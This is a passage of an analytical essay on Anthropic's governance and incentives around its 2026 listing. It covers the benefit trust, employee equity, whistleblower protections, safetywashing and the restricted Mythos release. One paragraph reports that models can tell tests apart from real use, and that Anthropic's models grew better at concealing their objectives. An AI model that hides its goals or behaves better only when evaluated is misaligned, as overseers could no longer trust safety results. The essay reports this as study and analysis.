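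The filing of 26 October largely settled this complaint. Its exhibits include the trust agreement and the founders' agreement, as Rijo's inventory shows, along with the charter and a stockholders' agreement. Anyone can now read them on the regulator's website. But the critics were right about the previous three years, because Anthropic could have published the trust agreement at any time and did so only when it was asking the public for money.

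### Who can stop a release

The *Wall Street Journal* report described the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust has less direct influence over model releases. Its trustees choose most of the board, which supervises the executives and staff who decide how to build and deploy Claude. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to leave release decisions to the board.

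Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's business, so the directors could order the chief executive to hold a model back even without such a rule. But they would first have to know that something was wrong. An explicit rule would make executives bring them the test results before every major release, even when the executives saw no problem.

Suppose a trustee learns two days before a model is due out that a safety test had alarming results, but the executives still want to release it on schedule. The trustee can urge Dario Amodei to delay it, since advising the company's leaders is part of the job. If he refuses, the trustee can ask the directors to step in. If they also refuse, the trustees can replace them, but almost certainly not before the release.

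The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. Advance notice gives the trustees time to persuade or replace directors. The same approach could work for releases if the notice period were long enough.

Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That description is fair if it means a check that works over years, through who joins the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act much more directly, by halting a particular release.

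### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic has promised to publish a report on its public benefit every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith" and that it owed the public an honest accounting.

The report measures progress toward five goals, which Anthropic calls pillars:

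- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

The two goals about safety take up six of the twelve pages of assessment, so Anthropic does not treat its public benefit as only a matter of useful products. The foreword is less balanced. It describes Claude designing proteins that could lead to new drugs, helping health workers respond to Ebola, and finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These benefits are real, but they also come from people using more of what Anthropic sells, so they don't help a reader judge what the company would do if the public benefit required it to sell less.

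The goals are hard to use as a test of one company. AI could weaken democracy over the next decade even if Anthropic does everything right, and others may deserve the credit if AI strengthens it. Amodei acknowledged part of this difficulty by distinguishing outcomes that the company controls from those that depend on governments and other organizations. A stricter standard would cover decisions that only Anthropic makes, such as how many releases it delayed for safety reasons and what the delays cost.

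The trustees contributed a two-page commentary at the end. Readers have some reason to give it more weight than the company's own chapters, since the trustees have no shares and can remove directors who ignore them. But it is not an audit, because the trustees chose most of the people who supervise Anthropic and so share responsibility for how the company is doing.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic also committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. It announced the commitment in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published eight days before the prospectus. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the issue price.

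Only the first 5 percent is a commitment, but the board may choose to add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and each increase built on the last, the fund could own 7 percent of the company at a value of $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion, and 9 percent at about $3.4 trillion, or roughly $300 billion.

Anthropic says it might use the money for large donations or give it directly to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. To keep these options open, it set up the fund as a wholly owned company instead of a charity. It has promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

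Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund can't appoint or dismiss directors. It belongs to Anthropic, holds non-voting shares, and depends on the company's success for its money. It could do an enormous amount of good with $70 billion, but it gives nobody outside Anthropic any power over how the company behaves.

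## Employees' shares, dissent and donations

Employees can restrain a company's leaders, and at frontier AI developers most employees are also shareholders. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of its shares at the listing, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If the total includes the founders' roughly $140 billion, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. Someone with that much money can afford to resign on principle, but also has a lot to lose if the share price falls.

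### How staff shares work

A company usually promises a new employee a grant of shares, which vests, or becomes the employee's property, in stages, commonly over four years. Suppose an engineer receives a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years, and she resigns after one. She keeps shares worth $1 million and gives up $3 million. If the share price has quadrupled in the meantime, she gives up $12 million, so the better the company does, the more it costs her to leave early.

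Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell. Employees mostly sell them in tender offers, which are organized sales to investors at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described one that Anthropic was preparing in February. The company decides when these sales happen and who can take part, which gives it some power even over former employees.

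A stock market listing ends that power only gradually, because insiders agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found that staff and other insiders, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the issue price, on the first day of trading. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait a year.

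The listing may discourage dissent over safety decisions at first and make it easier later. If Anthropic delayed a model in February and the share price fell, employees would lose money on shares they couldn't yet sell. By the summer, an employee who had sold enough shares to live on could oppose the company's leaders at much less personal risk.

### The share sale of November 2023

OpenAI's employees were expecting a tender offer when they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times what OpenAI had been worth early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

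So the staff had a financial reason to want him back, although many of them might have signed the letter anyway. Threatening to leave also carried little financial risk. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised that anyone who moved would have a role that matched their pay. Employees who wanted to stop a reckless release might not get such an offer, because any rival that could afford to make one might be planning a similar release. Although the revolt is good evidence that staff can defeat a board, it is only weak evidence that they would do so for safety.

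### Agreements not to criticize

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, expecting to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

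Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, some of which Altman had signed. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the provision within days and released most former employees from their promises.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is only partly reassuring. The threat could have kept former employees quiet without being carried out, and because of the secrecy clause, outsiders couldn't tell which of them were silent because they had no complaints.

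Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He wrote that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, and that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These agreements were less coercive than OpenAI's, because someone who refused to sign gave up a severance payment rather than shares they had already earned.

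But McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his had explicitly forbidden it, though he thought McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic began removing the clauses two weeks after the *Vox* report, so it seems to have been reacting to its rival's scandal rather than leading a race to the top on this practice.

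In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them about AI was legal.

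### Resignation and dismissal in 2026

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his shares would have vested. His resignation post, which has more than 115 million views, said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which counters the suspicion that such warnings are advertising. Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, but if anything this adds to his credibility, because they would lose value if the public turned against the whole industry.

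Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was concerned about what racing would lead it to do later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's willingness to write this less than seven weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus is a good sign for open disagreement at the company.

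OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reported on 1 October, is much harder to judge. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation and on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, roughly meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and notice when it plans something bad. Jasmine Wang worked on the safety team and coined the term "pacing", which a staff letter made popular in July.

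OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

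The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and believe they stayed within their job mandates. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything outside the company. Wang says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

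Both sides may be telling the truth as they see it. OpenAI has valuable secrets and good reason to insist on rules about them. The letter concedes that the company was writing its policies for the investigation during the work, so people could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule their managers thought was obvious. Without the specifics, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have been as harsh with employees who did the same thing but whose work was more convenient.

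Whoever is right, other staff who don't know what the offense was will probably avoid anything that resembles it, including frank conversations with outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned the promise, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

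### What whistleblower law covers

The California law that penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk also protects some whistleblowers. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

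This answers part of the complaint in the 2024 letter, because the danger an employee reports doesn't have to be illegal. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, and it protects them only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not have been protected, whatever he told them.

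Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It would protect an engineer who reported that the prospectus misdescribed a safety test, but not one who reported only that an accurately described test was too weak. Employees of private companies, including OpenAI, can still take evidence of securities violations to the federal regulator, whose rules forbid agreements that hinder such reports.

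In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would cover AI workers more broadly, including contractors. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Leaving and staying

On 8 October, the day the three researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is, which helps it recruit and reassure officials. Their work can also make models more reliable and so easier to sell. And people whose savings depend on the company may come to believe it is doing the right thing without noticing the influence.

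The case for employees who worry about safety staying at a company depends on who would replace them. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and the 50 who worry most about safety resign together. It loses 5 percent of its researchers until it hires more, so its progress barely slows. But it may have lost most of the people who would object to a dangerous release and know enough to argue well against it. Those who stay can also threaten to resign later.

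However, an argument for staying can last indefinitely, since there is always another model to make safer. One early Anthropic employee has described guarding against this by listing grounds for resigning, starting before joining and adding to the list as new subjects came up. The list includes a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the end of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. This approach seems wise, but a company that weakens its policies a little at a time might never do anything on such a list.

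### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. A month later, it was worth $112 billion at the issue price. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so nobody could sue a founder who changed their mind. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

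If the founders keep their pledge, each will still have about $4 billion at the issue price. The pledge weakens their personal interest in growth, because they would keep $20 of every extra $100 their shares earn. But growth would still appeal to someone who cares a lot about what the other $80 could do.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of stock therefore directs $4 million to charity. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* before the listing. *TechCrunch*'s estimate of the match comes to about 3 percent of the company.

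The table adjusts that estimate, which Canelakes gives at a share price of about $95, to two other prices.

| Source of donations | Value at the $83 issue price ($ billion) | Value at $91.88, the price on 4 December ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 112 | 124 |
| Shares pledged by staff | 20 | 22 |
| Company's match | 46 | 51 |
| Total | 178 | 197 |

Charities will have to wait for most of this money. The lock-ups delay share sales, and many employees give through donor-advised funds, which bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Much of it will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes unrelated to AI.

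### Safety groups and the share price

Even a small part of such sums would transform AI safety research, much of which takes place at nonprofits with few donors. One of the largest donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Pollard reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is another major donor to the field. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

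Critics worry that the people who are supposed to judge AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. If a damning report cut Anthropic's early December share price by a tenth, the donations in the table would shrink by about $20 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed in its history. Even without any threat, staff at the group that wrote the report might soften a conclusion, or a donor might decide to fund a group they found more constructive. METR has said in past reports that it took no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, but a rule against such fees doesn't by itself cover gifts from the companies' shareholders.

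The cryptographer Wei Dai took this danger seriously enough to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He said he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and feared becoming biased in its favor in what he thought and said. Evidence that money has silenced critics is mostly anecdotal, though, and there are counterexamples. Tallinn had owned Anthropic shares for almost two years when the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

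Defenders reply that the money would otherwise go elsewhere. Tallinn has argued that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same sum from venture capitalists, so refusing to invest would have changed little except how much he could later give away. He also sees the shares as a kind of insurance, because they should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money. He accepts that the appearance of approval was a real drawback.

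This is a convincing reason for donors to give, and for underfunded groups to accept. It doesn't make the groups independent, because they can have far more money than before and still be afraid of offending their donors. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares as soon as they are allowed to and giving cash, since the recipients would then lose nothing if the share price later fell.

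When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying grants it had promised, including some for AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good and who fund much AI safety work, have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Even if thousands of Anthropic employees give separately, their donations will all depend on the price of the same stock until they sell their shares.

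## How a safety commitment can bring in business

A reputation for safety can be worth money, since a promise of restraint may win over cautious business customers, recruits, investors and officials. Critics therefore argue that a safety commitment is weak evidence about a company's motives, because a company that cared only about profit would have reason to make one too. This positioning argument doesn't assume that anyone is lying, since a company can profit from a sincere promise.

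Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs at the University of Baltimore, went further in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*. He described Anthropic as a company bent on making its founders billionaires, and asked whether its altruism and its strategic interest fit together "a bit too neatly". The suspicion is reasonable, but the neat fit can't confirm it, because a sincere company would probably also have needed customers who reward its values to survive this long.

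### What Anthropic tells investors

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic calls its status as a public benefit corporation consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Daniela Amodei had made the commercial case more openly in a December 2025 interview with *WIRED*, arguing that the market would reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared publishing a model's failures to a car maker publishing its crash tests.

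The risk factors in the prospectus are gloomier. Anthropic warns that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also warns, Nolan reports, that its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they may overstate the harm from a safety reputation about as much as an executive overstates the benefit in an interview.

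Some writers for investors are much more confident. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* credits Anthropic's PBC status, its trust and its published safety research with making it the default choice in finance, law, defense and health care, where buyers screen suppliers for governance. Defense seems out of place on that list, given the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The piece is also a sales pitch, and buyers who screen suppliers may only be ruling out the worst ones before picking the best model.

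### Do customers pay for safety?

Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and half of the Fortune 500 pay it $100,000, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). It is harder to find out why these customers chose Anthropic.

The best survey evidence for the positioning argument comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic. In 2024 it surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. When asked why they had moved to a new language model, 46 percent cited security and safety, 44 percent price and 42 percent performance. These differences are too small to rank the reasons. A bank that cites "security and safety" probably means mostly that its customers' data won't leak, which has little to do with whether AI might one day escape human control. Menlo's report from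 mid-2025 concluded that buyers switched for performance.

Menlo, an Anthropic investor, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI. For programming, the figures were 54 and 21 percent. InterCapital presents the programming figures as independent survey data, although they match Menlo's. Payment records from the corporate card company Ramp are a sounder source because they don't depend on buyers' answers or on who surveys them. In February 2026, about a quarter of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and about a third paid OpenAI. Ramp counts customers and Menlo estimates spending, so both could be right.

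Neither measure shows why customers chose Anthropic. Its lead in programming suggests they chose it for quality, because programmers use these models all day and soon notice which one writes better code. Axios credited the company's strong position largely to its early focus on business customers. A rival could have focused on those customers early without promising anything about safety.

Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when Anthropic's models were less impressive than its rivals'. Anthropic's reputation for safety had changed little before Coxon resigned in September, near the end of the quarter. So changes in sales seem to follow the quality of the models, although a good reputation may still help Anthropic reach a buyer's shortlist.

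Some safety measures put off the cautious customers they are supposed to attract. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse, but hospitals and law firms often want their suppliers to keep nothing. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Fable, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned system that would run the checks on the customer's own computers instead.

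Fried also reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Outside experts believe that much of this use was distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another one on its answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop people from copying its product, so cutting off all these customers would be weak evidence that it was acting on principle, even if doing so cost $2 billion.

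### Recruits, investors and officials

The evidence on recruitment is stronger. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. OpenAI's much larger size may explain part of the gap, and so may the rapid rise in Anthropic's shares. But Google DeepMind, which had no such shares to offer, kept 78 percent of its staff, so money can't fully explain the differences in retention.

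Recruiting on a mission also has a drawback, because it brings in people who will object, sometimes to an audience of millions, if they think the company has abandoned the mission.

Safety's appeal to investors probably mattered most at the beginning. Anthropic's first round drew on safety donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz. Most of the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022, came from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded safety work. Those two rounds come to about half a percent of what Anthropic had raised by the time it filed to go public, but without them Amazon and Google might have had no company to invest in. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) argues that the premium investors once paid for a safety-minded lab should shrink, because safety now limits which customers the company can serve and how fast it can release products.

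Of all the audiences for a safety commitment, government officials respond least predictably. A reputation for safety may get a company invited to help write regulations, but it may also irritate a government that wants fewer of them. In 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic's own warnings may have had little to do with the order, but a company that describes its product as dangerous makes restrictions easier for officials to justify.

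### When a promise is a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would lose too much by imitating it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 using the example of education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find a degree much easier to earn than others do, employers can infer ability from the degree even when the course taught nothing useful.

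Suppose a company gains B if people believe its safety promise, and keeping the promise later costs K. If the company breaks the promise, someone finds out with probability p and the company loses P, so the expected penalty is p × P. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when K is smaller than p × P and breaks it otherwise. Its expected cost is therefore the smaller of K and p × P, and it makes the promise whenever B is larger than that.

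Suppose B is $5 billion and P is $10 billion. The table compares a company that cares only about money with one that also values keeping its promise for its own sake as much as it values $4 billion.

| Cost of keeping the promise (K) | Chance of discovery (p) | Expected penalty (p × P) | Cares only about money | Also values keeping its promise at $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 10% | $1 billion | Promises, then breaks it | Promises and keeps it |
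| $4 billion | 60% | $6 billion | Promises and keeps it | Promises and keeps it |
| $8 billion | 10% | $1 billion | Promises, then breaks it | Promises, then breaks it |
| $8 billion | 60% | $6 billion | Does not promise | Promises and keeps it |

The promise distinguishes the company with real principles from the purely commercial one only when keeping it costs $8 billion and discovery is likely. The purely commercial company would then lose at least $6 billion to gain $5 billion, so it doesn't make the promise. When keeping the promise costs $4 billion and discovery is likely, both companies keep it, and the public gets the same protection from each. When keeping it costs $8 billion but discovery is unlikely, even the company with real principles breaks it, since it would have to value its promise at more than $7 billion to keep it.

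Outsiders can do more by making broken promises easier to discover than by guessing what executives believe. If nobody can measure a promise, the chance of discovering that a company broke it is close to zero. In *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, experts told Ortutay (2026) that Anthropic's filing leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. If Anthropic instead promised to let a named outside group test every model before release, anyone could check whether it had kept that promise.

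The cost of keeping a safety commitment also grows with the company, because delaying a popular product costs more than delaying an obscure one. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when the company was worth $4 billion and had removed it by the time the company was worth $380 billion. The article acknowledges that this timing doesn't prove that the company's growth caused the removal.

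After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Dario Amodei the post of chief executive, or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. OpenAI was then worth many times as much as Anthropic, so Dubach reads the refusal as the most costly signal Amodei could have sent. It is decent evidence that Amodei cares about safety, but an ambitious man with no interest in safety might also have preferred running his own company to joining one whose staff were threatening to leave.

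### From ethics washing to safetywashing

Environmentalists have complained since the 1980s about greenwashing, in which a company advertises small or imaginary environmental virtues. Around 2018 critics of the technology industry began to write about "ethics washing". The legal scholar Ben Wagner argued that companies were offering ethical principles as a substitute for regulation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to guidelines he had helped write as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had worked on a list of AI uses that Europe should never permit, and said industry representatives objected to the phrase "red lines" and that it disappeared from the text.

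Safetywashing means presenting ordinary commercial or capability work as a contribution to safety. The word spread among AI safety researchers after Adam Scholl used it as the title of an essay in 2022. It is a more specific problem than ethics washing, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to cause harm by accident and is easier to sell.

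In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues measured how closely results on safety benchmarks follow models' general capabilities. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on general tests, such as mathematics and factual knowledge, into one capability score. They then compared these scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark. Results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment, followed the capability scores closely. A company could therefore raise these results by making its models bigger, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

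Scores for social bias, by contrast, had little to do with capability, and more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve by themselves as models grow. Truthfulness still matters, but their finding means that a company deserves no special credit for an improvement that would have come anyway.

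In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not yet as well as people could. A model may therefore behave better in a safety test than it does for customers, which helps a company advertise a good score but makes the score harder to interpret. Nolan reports that Anthropic has told investors its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

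Anthropic's current models allow a cleaner comparison because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent. The safeguards therefore made the product slightly worse at this test, which is the opposite of safetywashing in Ren's sense. But the figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure how much legitimate work the safeguards obstruct, not how many attackers get past them.

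### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not put it on general sale. It said the model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks), its first for a model that customers couldn't buy.

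Anthropic gave access to its new model only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers could use them. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Most businesses that already paid for Claude had to wait. Several of the chosen companies were Anthropic's investors or suppliers, but they also run software that billions of people depend on, so a list chosen purely for the public's benefit would have looked much the same.

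Sam Altman called this fear-based marketing. In remarks that Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes, he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell the people under it a shelter for $100 million. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. The $100 million in his joke resembles a real figure, but in reality the money went the other way. Anthropic gave participants up to $100 million in usage credits. It was hardly a sacrifice, as the company earned more than that every day in the second quarter. Once the credits ran out, Anthropic charged participants $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.)

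Altman's own company had provided the best precedent for his complaint. In February 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages. Dario Amodei, who worked there at the time, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. When OpenAI published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who remembered this had some reason to doubt the next such warning.

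But this time a government laboratory checked, and it published its results within a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

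Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the prices Anthropic charged participants, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. With three successes in ten attempts, one complete takeover would cost at most about $42,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because no defenders were watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that it couldn't say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model finished the network attack in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version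 had failed to complete.

The danger was real, which also made the warning good advertising. An accurate warning can bring in more business than an exaggerated one, because customers can confirm it. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) read the institute's report as support for Anthropic's claims. He also cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more tokens the testers used. If that holds in general, defenders must spend more on searching for weaknesses than attackers do, and Anthropic sells the tokens they would need.

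The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also "substantially exceeded" the institute's forecast of how fast hacking ability would grow, so the institute's results don't show that only Anthropic had such a model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The restriction could therefore only give defenders a head start. The initial partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations to join. But it acknowledged that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, so defenders weren't getting the full benefit of the head start.

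In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had yet developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. About a week later it released Fable 5, which Barlow (2026), in *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, described as a public version of Mythos with extensive safety controls. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, but it is more likely that the company had solved an easier problem than that it had exaggerated the danger for publicity. Blocking most hacking requests is much simpler than helping defenders while refusing attackers, and TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the less restricted model for approved users.

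Anthropic still sells Mythos only to organizations it has vetted, which now include biologists as well as security teams. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than in April. If Anthropic restricted access to charge more, it was able to do so only briefly.

Anthropic may also have restricted access to Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The model cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's best public model at the time, which suggests that it needed far more computing power, and Anthropic was short of computing power that spring. If it had to ration access anyway, it could do so in a way that looked responsible. This doesn't rule out a real concern about safety, but it would mean that the restriction cost Anthropic much less than the lost sales suggest.

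### Telling the explanations apart

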